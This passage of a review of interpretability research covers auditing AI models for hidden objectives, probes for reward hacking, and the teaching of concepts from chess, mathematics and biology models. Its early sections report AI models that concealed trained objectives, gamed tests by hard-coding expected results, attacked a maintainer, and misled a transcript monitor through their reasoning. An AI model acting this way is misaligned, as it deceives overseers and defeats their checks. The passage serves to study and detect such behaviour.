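Mythos 5 also gave invalid reasons in its arguments more often than any other model tested. For example, it often took a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent. A human who used such an assistant would have the same file, so it was no evidence either way.

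These results, which came from edited text, direct questions and written reasoning, show that a model can answer a question about an action correctly and still take that action. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that safety training may generalise differently to direct questions and to long tasks, but they could not test this without details of how Anthropic trained the model. An activation study might help, for instance by checking whether the model represents the maintainer as a real person both when it is attacking and when it is answering questions.

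### Audits with a known answer

Nobody knows the correct explanation of the Mythos 5 incidents, so nobody can say how often the activation readings were right. To measure the reliability of such methods, researchers use model organisms, which are models trained to have a particular fault. They ask investigators who haven't been told what the fault is to find it.

Anthropic ran the best-known exercise of this kind in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025). The researchers trained a model to find and exploit errors in reward models, the models that grade responses during training, and then to conceal this objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective. Those three could examine the model's weights and training data, while the fourth could only send it prompts.

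The successful teams' tools included SAEs, but the exercise doesn't show that the teams needed them, given how much they could learn from a text search of the training data. The fourth team had neither the weights nor the training data, so its failure doesn't show which of the two mattered. Four teams are also too few for a reliable comparison, and nobody can rerun the exercise with people who already know the answer.

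In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the human teams with an AI agent that can repeat an audit as often as necessary. They trained versions of a Llama model to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or inventing citations. Some versions learned the behaviour from example conversations, others from documents that described it. They then trained each version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. This produced 56 models. The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, audited each model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended every audit with ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the audit succeeded if any guess was right.

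With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits. The best additional tool raised this to 58.0% without using the model's internals. This tool removed the chat format, so that the model continued a piece of text, and used a helper model to write many varied openings. Interpretability tools did less well. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%, while the text-continuation tool reached 86.6%. On models with the stronger training, the interpretability tools made the agent slightly worse on average. Steering models towards honesty lowered the overall success rate to 22.3%, because steered models often confessed to faults they didn't have and the agent wasted time on them.

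SAEs clearly helped in one case, a model trained to be sceptical of AI regulation. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led the auditing agent to ask about policy. With SAEs, the agent found the behaviour in 8 of 16 audits, compared with 1 of 16 using chat alone. But activation oracles succeeded in 14 of 16, and two black-box tools in 15 of 16.

In other cases the agent had the evidence but did not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The SAE found a feature for the input and output formats of such problems, but the agent kept asking generic coding questions. Sheshadri and colleagues call this a tool-to-agent gap, and a more capable agent might narrow it.

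Text continuation may have succeeded partly because of how the models were trained. A model that has learned a behaviour from documents tends to reproduce those documents when it continues raw text, but misbehaviour that develops during reinforcement learning may leave no similar documents to recover.

In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) measured how much such choices matter. They trained 61 small models to have one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of bringing up submarines in discussions of the military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Without this adjustment, models trained with one method might seem easier to audit only because their quirks were stronger.

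The ease of detection still varied widely, and no training method was consistently the easiest to audit across quirks, tools and base models. Activation oracles, which are models that answer questions about activations, identified the quirk 41.1% of the time on average. They identified it only 16.3% of the time in new models that Szablewski and colleagues trained to imitate the first ones' responses. They did so just 10.8% of the time with the most realistic method, in which the researchers built the quirk into the data for a model's original preference training instead of adding it afterwards. SAEs gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main comparison.

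One possible reason is that the unnatural style of special-purpose training data leaves a trace in the activations. A model that learns from another model's ordinary responses would not pick up this trace. If so, tests on conventional model organisms exaggerate how well the tools would work on faults that arise naturally. The tools also worked best when researchers could compare the model with a version from before it acquired the quirk. Outside investigators often have no such version, although a developer that saves checkpoints during training may have one.

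These models had about a billion parameters and quirks such as a preference for pasta, so the exact figures probably won't apply to a large model that deceives its users. But they are still a good reason not to trust a tool that has succeeded on only one kind of model organism.

### Probes for reward hacking

To catch misbehaviour as it happens, rather than reconstruct it months later, a developer can have a second language model read every transcript, but what the transcript says may mislead this monitor. When Anthropic ran one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 incident, it flagged only about 1% of the actions, because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. With the reasoning removed, it flagged about 50%. But the monitor caught the internal research model's attack only because that model had written about the harm in its reasoning. It flagged nothing when given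 only the commands and results.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) proposes probes as an alternative. Reward hacking means getting a high score through a shortcut the developers did not intend, such as finding the answer key or exploiting a bug in the grader. Goodfire ran three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common benchmarks for agents and found reward hacking in 50–96% of runs. These rates cover quite different kinds of conduct, including copying a remembered solution when told to solve the problem independently.

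Goodfire took a difference of means over simple artificial code examples to find a direction that signals reward hacking. It then searched internet text for passages that strongly activated this direction. These included one about computer makers who design for the speed test rather than for speed, and another about an image-processing system that cheated by hiding information it would need later.

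These passages are good evidence that the direction represents something like gaming a measure, but the claim in the title is stronger. A model can also represent cheating when it reads a warning against it, or when it considers a shortcut and then rejects it. To show that the signal tracks the model's own conduct, researchers would need to take runs in which a model discusses cheating and compare those where it cheats with those where it behaves honestly.

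Goodfire reports that its probes catch cases that language models reading the written reasoning miss, and that the probes work well beyond their training data. It considers a second language model too slow and expensive for monitoring at scale. Probes are certainly much cheaper, but only someone who runs the model can use them, while a language model can be used by anyone with the transcripts.

The value of such a probe depends heavily on its false-alarm rate and on how common hacking is. Suppose a probe catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 5% of honest runs. If half of 100,000 runs are hacks, it produces 45,000 correct flags and 2,500 false ones. If only one run in 1,000 is a hack, it produces 90 correct flags and 4,995 false ones, so fewer than 2% of the flags are right. The first case resembles Goodfire's benchmarks, and the second is closer to a search for rare incidents.

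When misbehaviour is rare, a probe would work better as a first filter that chooses which transcripts a language model should read. A simple scan that takes little compute can also do this filtering. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for further incidents, scanning for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, left only 9.2 million for Claude to review.

Goodfire suggests using the probes to stop runs in which a model is cheating and to find faulty tasks that encourage cheating. Neither use changes the training reward, which reduces the risk that the model learns to evade the probe.

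### Assessors inside OpenAI

The assessments that OpenAI announced in November 2026 give Goodfire a chance to use such methods on models that outsiders can't normally examine. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), assessors may get access to model checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff, depending on what an assessment needs. Goodfire's researchers will analyse model internals to monitor and debug training runs and improve alignment.

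The findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to make safety improvements. OpenAI says that Goodfire will also publish findings as the work progresses. More is public about the terms for Apollo Research, another assessor, though Goodfire's terms may be different. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but can't ask for removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

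Mowshowitz welcomes the assessments and the choice of organisations, but argues that the assessments fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Altman said that independent evaluators would have the same access as employees, but these assessors get only the access that OpenAI agrees each assessment needs. Mowshowitz also reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the conditions unacceptable.

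Mowshowitz writes that Goodfire's part in particular "seems a lot like Goodfire doing contract work for OpenAI". The comparison with METR, a non-profit evaluator, supports this. METR will set its own priorities in searching OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misbehaviour that the company's tests may have missed, whereas Goodfire's job is mainly to help OpenAI's researchers fix problems. Goodfire's work may well make the models safer, but the public would learn more about them from an assessor whose main task was to report its findings.

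## Learning from models in chess and mathematics

People who want to learn chess or mathematics from a model can test what they have learned without the model, whereas an investigator who explains why a model misbehaved can rarely check the explanation against a known answer.

In chess, researchers find a concept in the model, check that a learner can pick it up from examples, and discard it if people already know it. They then teach the remaining concepts to strong players and test the players on new positions. In mathematics, the model only has to supply a good clue, because mathematicians establish the result by proving it.

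### Human concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) trained probes to predict human chess concepts from its activations. Many of the concepts became predictable around the point in training when the program's opening play was developing fastest. If AlphaZero represents familiar concepts, it may well represent unfamiliar ones too. But training a probe requires labelled examples, which people can't provide for a concept they don't have.

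The later layers may be the best place to look for concepts that are new to people. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another network that plays at grandmaster level. They could read concepts such as control of the centre from its early layers with up to 85% accuracy, but from its deeper layers with only 50–65%. They call the deeper representations alien. Another possible explanation is that the deeper layers mainly compute the next move and keep less information about the board.

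### Finding concepts that people lack

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, got round the lack of labels by using AlphaZero's choices instead. To pick a move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations, or lines, and uses its network to judge them. The researchers took the line it preferred and a line it rejected, recorded the network's activations after each move, and looked for a direction v that gives the preferred line a higher score throughout:

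v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ for every move t

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the activations after t moves of the preferred and rejected lines, and the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding the results. Suppose each activation has two numbers, and the activations are (3, 1) then (4, 2) along the preferred line and (1, 1) then (2, 5) along the rejected one. The direction (1, 0) qualifies because it gives the preferred line scores of 3 and 4 and the rejected line scores of 1 and 2. The direction (0, 1) fails because, after the second move, it gives the preferred line 2 and the rejected line 5. Many directions usually qualify, and the researchers favoured those with most weights at zero.

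Any two lines differ in many ways, so they added comparisons with other rejected lines that branched off later. For concepts that AlphaZero tries to avoid, such as the loss of a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 Elo rating points apart, so the stronger would score about 61% against the weaker. A concept that explains their disagreement is probably one AlphaZero learned late.

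**Teachability.** The researchers tested whether a direction was useful by teaching it to an earlier version of AlphaZero, one that agreed with the final version on fewer than a fifth of the test positions for that direction. They trained this student to copy the final version's choices on some positions that fitted the direction, then tested it on others. Students improved much more with these examples than with random positions from AlphaZero's games, so the improvement did not come only from having a stronger teacher. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidate directions.

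**Novelty.** The researchers then ran AlphaZero's network on its own games and on grandmasters' games, and extracted a set of basic directions from each. They kept a concept only if the directions from AlphaZero's games rebuilt it more accurately than the same number of directions from human games, no matter how many were used. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates after both filters.

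The novelty filter compares games, which are an imperfect guide to what people know. A grandmaster may understand an idea but avoid it because it is risky against a human opponent. Schut and colleagues accept that judging novelty is partly subjective, especially because their method doesn't describe concepts in words.

### Teaching the grandmasters

The human students were four grandmasters, all current or former world champions. Each studied three or four concepts without being told what they were. They first solved four puzzles per concept unaided, then saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's lines, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

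In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a natural developing move. AlphaZero first moved it to g5, which provoked Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and then retreated it to e3. The pawn on h6 weakens Black's king enough that White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and still stand better, whereas White would be lost if the pawn had not advanced.

| Grandmaster | Solved before | Solved after |
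|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 |

Everyone improved, and the overall success rate rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, because eight rises, three ties and two falls that average 0.85 must have a standard error of at least 0.3. The gain may still be more than luck, but the evidence is much weaker than the published figure suggests.

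Practice could also explain some of the gain. After a dozen puzzles with surprising answers, a player may learn to distrust the obvious move without learning any particular concept. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, though they think players of this strength look for moves that aren't obvious anyway. They call the study a proof of concept and say that statistical conclusions would need a larger one.

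The study describes no control group of players. The grandmasters saw positions and AlphaZero's lines, much as they would when preparing with an ordinary chess engine, but never saw a concept direction. The researchers used interpretability only to choose the examples. To test whether this produced better examples, they could have taught other players with random positions from AlphaZero's games, as they did with the AI students. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a similar control in a study of simpler chess tactics, which compared learners who received a real explanation with others who received an empty one or none. Until someone runs a comparison like this with strong players, the results are better evidence that grandmasters can learn from AlphaZero than that looking inside it helps them do so.

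### Learning by copying

People can learn from game programs without looking inside them. Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues (2026), in *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go*, analysed professional games from 1980 to 2026. They used a Go program to estimate who would end up with each point, and from this measured how strongly the unsettled areas of the board depended on each other. Professionals now keep more of these areas unsettled at once than they did before 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo beat a top player, and on this measure their play is closer to the engines'.

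The rise began after 2008, when weaker programs were already improving, so AlphaGo can't be the whole cause. Game records also don't show how players trained. Training with engines is still a plausible explanation for much of the change, and it needs no access to activations. An interpretability method for teaching chess or Go has to work better than training with engines.

Interpretability research might help people learn from a chess network if the network contains knowledge that its moves don't show. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) investigates puzzles in which a network's intermediate layers favour the right move but its final output is a different one, so a player who studied only the output would miss the right move. The output usually replaces a sacrifice or similar tactic with a quieter move, perhaps because training gave the network a general preference for safe play.

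*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) examines a similar mistake in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero's design. White could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8%, against 35.8% for a pawn capture. The researchers used transcoders for the MLPs and a comparable method for attention, which the attribution graphs for Claude had held fixed. They traced the mistake to features that gave too much weight to defence around one pawn, and supported this by intervening on them. This is a good explanation of the network's blind spot, but it teaches chess players nothing new, because any competent player already knows to give checkmate.

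### From a network to a theorem

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that don't change when someone bends the loop without cutting it. Some invariants, including a whole number called the signature, come from algebra. Others, such as volume, come from the geometry of the space around the knot. Davies, Veličković and colleagues suspected an undiscovered connection between the two kinds (*Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, 2021).

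They trained a network to predict the signature from geometric measurements. It was right for 78% of the knots in a held-out set, compared with 25% by chance, so the signature and the geometry were probably connected. To find out which measurements mattered, they calculated the gradient of the error with respect to each one and averaged its size over all the knots. Three stood out: a number λ, and the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ. A new network with only these three as inputs did as well as the first.

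The mathematicians combined the three into a single quantity, the natural slope, which is the real part of λ/μ. If μ is 1 + i and λ is 8, then λ/μ is 4 − 4i and the slope is 4. The signature is roughly half the slope, so here it should be about 2. A linear model with the slope as its only input also reached 78%. The team then conjectured that the gap between twice the signature, σ, and the slope could not grow faster than the volume:

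|2σ − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets supported this, but it is false. The team built about 36,000 knots of a special kind to test it and found counterexamples. They then proved a revised version:

|2σ − slope| ≤ c × volume / r³

Here c is another constant and r is the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot becomes.

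The first conjecture shows why a proof can settle a question that no probe can. Probe accuracy and attribution scores are measured on a sample, and a pattern that holds for millions of knots may fail for the next one. The theorem covers all of the infinitely many hyperbolic knots (knots whose surrounding space has hyperbolic geometry), and mathematicians can check the proof without trusting the network, the data or the attribution method.

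The proof doesn't explain the network, though. According to *Mathematical reasoning and the computer* (2025), nobody could make sense of the learned function in human terms, but knowing which inputs mattered was enough of a clue. People can therefore learn something true from a model they still don't understand.

### Whether simpler statistics would have been enough

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition*, Davis (2021) argues that the network contributed very little to the knot theorem. The mathematicians chose the candidate measurements, invented the slope, found the counterexamples and wrote the proof. The network only showed that three of about a dozen measurements were enough to predict the signature. Davis thinks conventional statistics would probably have found the same thing, given so few inputs and 2.7 million examples.

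Davis didn't run that comparison. A plain linear regression on the original measurements might have missed part of the pattern, because the slope involves dividing one quantity by another, but other standard methods can handle nonlinear relationships. *KAN* (2024) gives the criticism some support. It used a different type of neural network, whose structure people can read more directly, and identified the same three measurements without an attribution step. It suggests that many scientific tasks of this kind may need little computation. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise advises mathematicians to try simple models first, because these often match deep networks on structured mathematical data.

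Davis is probably right about the knots, but he exempts the other result in the paper by Davies and colleagues. That result concerns a 40-year-old conjecture that a certain polynomial associated with a pair of permutations depends only on the shape of a graph connecting them. The graphs can have 362,880 nodes, far too many for anyone to develop an intuition about them. Davies and colleagues trained a network to predict the polynomial from the graph and used gradients to find the most influential nodes. Among these nodes, edges that represent a swap with the first or last item of a permutation were unexpectedly common, even though the network had never received labels for the edges.

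This observation led the mathematicians to divide each graph into two parts and prove a formula that computes the polynomial from those parts. The proof needs one particular division, which they could not find from the unlabelled graph, so they had not proved the original conjecture. They proposed that any division of the same type would work, and confirmed this by computer for about three million cases. Attribution gave them a clue that a regression on a dozen numbers could not have provided.

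### Reading an algorithm out of a network

Davies and colleagues used attribution to find important inputs, and people worked out the rest. Huang, Jackson and Lee (2026), in *Discovering a Zeta Map Algorithm on Dyck Paths via Mechanistic Interpretability*, came closer to extracting a whole procedure from a network. A Dyck path is a sequence of equally many up-steps and down-steps that never goes below its starting height. The zeta map turns each path into another, and mathematicians use it to show that two formulas for the same numbers agree. Mathematicians already had several ways to compute the map, so the researchers could check everything the network did.

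They trained a very small transformer (the type of network behind most language models) on paths with 13 up-steps. As it produced an output, its attention went first to high points on the input path and then often moved down the slopes. It never went to the up-steps, and blocking attention to them barely changed the model's accuracy. A probe could read the height at each position with 84% accuracy.

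These clues led the researchers to a new algorithm, which they call the scaffolding map. For example, the path up, up, down, up, down, down has two peaks at height 2, reached by its second and fourth steps. The algorithm first reads those two steps from right to left: up, up. It then moves one step outwards from each peak and reads the fifth, third and first steps: down, down, up. Finally, it continues along the remaining slope and reads the sixth step, down. The output is up, up, down, down, up, down.

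Huang and colleagues proved that the algorithm gives the zeta map for paths of every length, apart from a difference in the direction of reading, though the network seems to carry out only a fuzzy version of it. They also warn that larger models may use more complicated methods, and that even small ones may find different solutions when trained from different random weights.

Most related work has recovered mathematics that people already knew. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) finds that networks with different circuits use the same overall method for modular addition, an approximate form of a classical theorem about remainders. *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?* (2026) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, and probes could often identify the elements of certain subgroups, although the training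 data contained no mention of subgroups. These studies are useful tests of interpretability methods because the researchers could recognise a right answer.

Language models offer another way to get new mathematics from AI. *AI Discovery in Combinatorics* (2026) gives language-model agents tools for exploring mathematical objects and testing candidate solutions, then lets them choose how to search. It notes that an earlier system, which evolved programs written by a language model, rediscovered one known correspondence between Dyck paths but failed on an open problem. When a search succeeds, it produces a program or proof that a mathematician can read. Interpretability is more useful when a model performs well but can't output what it has learned in a readable form, as with AlphaZero.

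## Drawing testable hypotheses from biology models

Biologists can't quickly check an idea from a model the way grandmasters can try out a chess idea at the board or mathematicians can prove a theorem that a network suggested. As Goodfire points out, nobody can glance at a DNA sequence and see what it means. A feature in a DNA model is a number attached to such a sequence, so even an expert can't tell by eye what the feature detects.

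Researchers work in stages. They compare a model's features with databases of known biology, look more closely at the features that match nothing, and form a testable hypothesis. They check its prediction with a simple model on new data and, if it holds up, in the laboratory. Many features have passed the early stages, but very few have been tested in the laboratory.

### Matching features to known biology

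A protein is a chain of amino acids. Protein language models learn by predicting hidden amino acids from the rest of the chain, without being told what any part of the protein does. Swiss-Prot, a database that experts maintain, records this information, such as which parts of a protein bind to metals or speed up a reaction. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) trained SAEs on a small protein model called ESM-2 and compared their features with 433 kinds of Swiss-Prot label.

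They scored each match by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active positions that have the label, and recall is the share of the labelled positions that the feature finds. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

One feature was active on just two amino acids in each tyrosine recombinase domain, the working part of an enzyme that cuts and rejoins DNA. Its precision was 1, but these domains are hundreds of amino acids long, so its recall was 0.011 and its F1 about 0.02. That F1 seems too low for a feature that was active in every domain in the test. Simon and Zou therefore counted a domain as found if the feature was active anywhere inside it, which raised both recall and F1 to 1. The change is reasonable, though it also makes it easier for a feature to count as a match.

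With this score, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched some label with an F1 above 0.5, compared with at most 46 neurons. Each SAE had 10,240 features and each layer only 320 neurons, so the gap is smaller in percentage terms, with about 25% of features and 14% of neurons matching in the best results. The features also covered many more kinds of label, 143 compared with 15. But the "neurons" in this comparison were the coordinates of the running total that every layer adds to. Simon and Zou did not test neurons inside the MLPs, which Arora and colleagues later found to be much better units in language models.

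Simon and Zou also trained SAEs on a copy of ESM-2 with shuffled weights. Hundreds of features matched a single type of amino acid, but none matched a more complex Swiss-Prot label. The complex matches found in the original model must therefore depend on something ESM-2 learned. Automatic labelling could not show such a dependence when Heap and colleagues trained SAEs on random language models.

Evo 2 is a much larger model, trained on 9 trillion letters of DNA from all domains of life. The Arc Institute, one of Goodfire's partners, led the project, described in *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Nature, 2026). The team looked for features that were more active in stretches of DNA containing a known element, such as a gene, than in other stretches. They found features for the coding and non-coding parts of genes, for the places where certain proteins attach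 to DNA, and for common shapes in the proteins that genes encode. Some of these features also marked the coding parts of genes in the woolly mammoth, whose genome was not in the training data.

All these matches are rediscoveries. They help check the method, as did the familiar concepts that probes found in AlphaZero, but a feature that matches a database label gives biologists no information that isn't already in the database.

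Another Evo 2 feature detects prophages, which are viruses that have inserted their DNA into a bacterium's genome. It is also active on the snippets of viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as part of their immune system. When the Evo 2 team scrambled these snippets, the feature stayed active, so they concluded that the model associates the snippets with viruses instead of memorising viral sequences. Alternatively, the feature might respond to the repeats on either side.

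*LAMBDA* (Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues, 2026) independently tested this feature on 80 bacterial genomes containing 386 verified prophages. The feature clearly marked the prophages in some genomes but was noisy or active in the wrong places in others. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing, averaged 0.636. A classifier trained on the same model's activations scored 0.680, and geNomad, a conventional tool, scored 0.11 higher than the classifier. The feature does detect prophages, but biologists have better tools for finding them. Examples from a few well-known genomes had made it look more reliable than it was.

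### Features that match nothing

A feature without a match in the database may represent new biology, something the database left out, or a quirk of the data. Databases have gaps. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, which describes an SAE for finding short functional patterns in proteins, notes that the main database of such patterns listed only about 350 by 2025.

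Simon and Zou used their features to find two gaps in Swiss-Prot, although another database, InterPro, already had the missing information. One feature marks a single amino acid in the Nudix box, a pattern found in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had a Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro recorded a Nudix pattern in the exception. Another feature led them to a peptidase S1 domain that was recorded in InterPro but unlabelled in Swiss-Prot.

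A third feature was active next to the places where one bacterial enzyme binds a sugar compound and magnesium. Related enzymes also activated the feature, but Swiss-Prot listed no binding sites for them, so Simon and Zou proposed binding sites at the corresponding positions. They say these sites still need to be validated.

Simon and Zou write that apparent false alarms often turn out to be missing labels, but they support this with a few chosen examples. Lindsey and colleagues give a better idea of how often this happens. They reviewed the genes in 305 regions where at least two DNA models had detected a prophage and the reference data listed none. They classed 22 regions (about 7%) as likely prophages and 92 as possible ones. Most of the rest had only a weak viral signal or looked like other kinds of mobile DNA. These detections came from classifiers, and SAE features may do better or worse,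 but a researcher who follows up unmatched activations should expect many to be false alarms.

Language models can now describe features faster than anyone can check them. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), GPT-5 labelled all 16,384 features of a sparse autoencoder for a protein model with 6 billion parameters. It assigned 2,984 of them to the places where proteins bind other molecules. These labels make the features easy to search.

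*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein shapes, warns that a feature's label can sound coherent but be false. For example, a label might describe a pattern at one end of the protein chain when the feature is also active at the other end. Its method turns each label into a prediction that could fail. This is useful because a biologist can reject such a label by looking at a few more proteins before planning an experiment.

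Some features directly suggest an experiment. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* examined a model that predicts the temperature at which a nanobody, a small piece of an antibody, unfolds. Features associated with high temperatures picked out structures already known to stabilise nanobodies, along with amino acids that nobody had linked to stability. A laboratory could replace one of these amino acids and test whether the nanobody unfolds at a lower temperature.

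### The Alzheimer's study

The best-known attempt to derive a new medical finding from a model's features involved DNA fragments in blood. Dying cells release DNA, which enzymes cut into fragments. Inside a cell, about 147 base pairs (the letters of DNA) wrap around each of many protein spools, and about 20 more next to each spool are also partly protected. The enzymes mostly cut between the protected stretches, so the most common fragment length in blood is about 167 base pairs. *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* explains that DNA fragments from tumours tend to be shorter, which makes fragment length a promising signal for detecting cancer.

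The neuroscience company Prima Mente trained Pleiades, a model with 7 billion parameters, on human DNA and its methylation, a pattern of chemical tags that differs between cell types and helps control which genes are active. Prima Mente then used the model's activations to train a classifier for Alzheimer's disease on blood samples from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis. The classifier worked well, but Prima Mente didn't know which signals it used.

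Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers*, published in January 2026, describes the search for these biomarkers. Probes on the classifier's last layer could accurately predict a DNA fragment's length and methylation, but predicted its position in the genome less accurately. To find out what information the classifier used, the researchers trained an SAE on the same layer and used gradient attribution. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

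They also plotted the model's activations for fragments of different lengths and found a U-shaped curve. They suggest that the model treats certain lengths specially, including 167. This is weak support for a link with disease. The paper's description of the curve is inconsistent, since one passage has it bending least at 167 and another has its curvature peaking there. The model could also easily treat 167 differently just because it is the most common length.

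The researchers then replaced Pleiades with a simple classifier that people could read. They chose seven measures of fragment length, such as the median and the share of fragments too short to wrap around a spool. They calculated each measure in 354 regions of the genome, which gave 7 × 354 = 2,478 candidates. To narrow these down, in each of 100 rounds they drew a random sample from the training group and selected the candidates that best distinguished patients from healthy people. They kept the 11 candidates they had selected in at least 90 rounds.

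Repeating the selection doesn't protect against coincidence, because a measure that happens to separate the original 81 people will also separate most random samples of them. With 2,478 candidates, about 124 would pass a standard 5% significance test even if fragment length had nothing to do with Alzheimer's. The result therefore depends on how well the 11 measures work for other people. Goodfire tested them on 25 people from a different study, OPTIMA.

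Goodfire reports the results as AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Suppose three patients score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two healthy people score 0.5 and 0.2. The patient scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a patient and a healthy person, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect test gives 1.

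The researchers applied the same selection process to two other kinds of measure, methylation and an estimate of which cell types the DNA came from. They also tried combinations.

| Measures used | AUROC for the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56 to 0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29 to 0.79 |
| Cell types | 0.54 | 0.31 to 0.78 |
| Fragment length and methylation | 0.84 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
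| Fragment length and cell types | 0.83 | 0.65 to 0.96 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66 to 0.97 |

### Whether fragment length really beat methylation

The intervals are wide because there are only 25 people. If 12 of them had Alzheimer's, there would be 156 pairs, and each patient would appear in 13 of them. A single patient whose score fell from the top to the bottom would lower the AUROC by 0.08. That is more than the 0.06 gained by adding the other measures to fragment length, so we can't tell from the table whether the combinations are better than fragment length alone.

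The interval for fragment length stays above 0.5, so the signal is probably more than chance. Its advantage over methylation is less certain. If the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.23 would have a 95% interval of roughly −0.09 to 0.55, which includes zero. Both classifiers scored the same 25 people, so a direct comparison could be more precise, but Goodfire doesn't report one. The researchers also built their own methylation classifier, so its score of 0.55 isn't the accuracy of a published test, and they may have had too few people to train it well.

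### Confounding

A signal that separates patients from healthy people may have nothing to do with the disease. The review *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* lists several things that affect fragment measurements, including the collection tube, how a laboratory spins the blood, and the enzymes it uses to prepare the DNA. Eating also affects them. The share of short fragments in healthy people's blood rose half an hour after a meal, and the trend had reversed after two hours. If a clinic drew patients' blood after breakfast and healthy volunteers came in without eating, a classifier could learn to separate the two groups by whether they had eaten.

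As a sensible precaution, Goodfire ranked each person's 354 regions on each measure and used the ranks in place of the original values. If slow processing shortens every fragment by 5 base pairs, median lengths of 160, 165 and 170 in three regions become 155, 160 and 165, but their ranks are still 1, 2 and 3. Ranking can't remove an effect that is stronger in some regions than in others. Poor handling could well have such an effect, because enzymes cut exposed DNA more easily than DNA on a protein spool. A meal could too, because it changes which tissues release DNA into the blood.

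Age is another possible confounder. *Genomic and fragmentomic landscapes of cell-free DNA in aging and disease*, a study of 1,446 people, found that the sizes of fragments and their pattern across the genome change with age. But patients and healthy people in the group of 81 had similar ages, so age is unlikely to explain why the selection process picked these 11 measures.

Testing on a separate study also helps, because differences in how one study handled blood samples should not improve predictions in another unless both studies handled patients' blood differently from healthy people's in a similar way. Goodfire accepts that fragment length may reflect a confounder and says that establishing a biological mechanism would take experiments.

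The researchers also tried their final classifier on data from people with Parkinson's disease, where its AUROC was 0.51, with an interval of 0.41 to 0.62. Goodfire takes this as a sign that the classifier might distinguish Alzheimer's from other brain diseases. It is also mild evidence that the classifier isn't detecting a general difference in how clinics handle blood from patients and volunteers, since that might have shown up in the Parkinson's data too. But a classifier that didn't work on the new dataset would give the same result. A stronger test would include people with Alzheimer's, people with Parkinson's and healthy people in one study, with one laboratory processing all the blood.

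### Whether the signal was new

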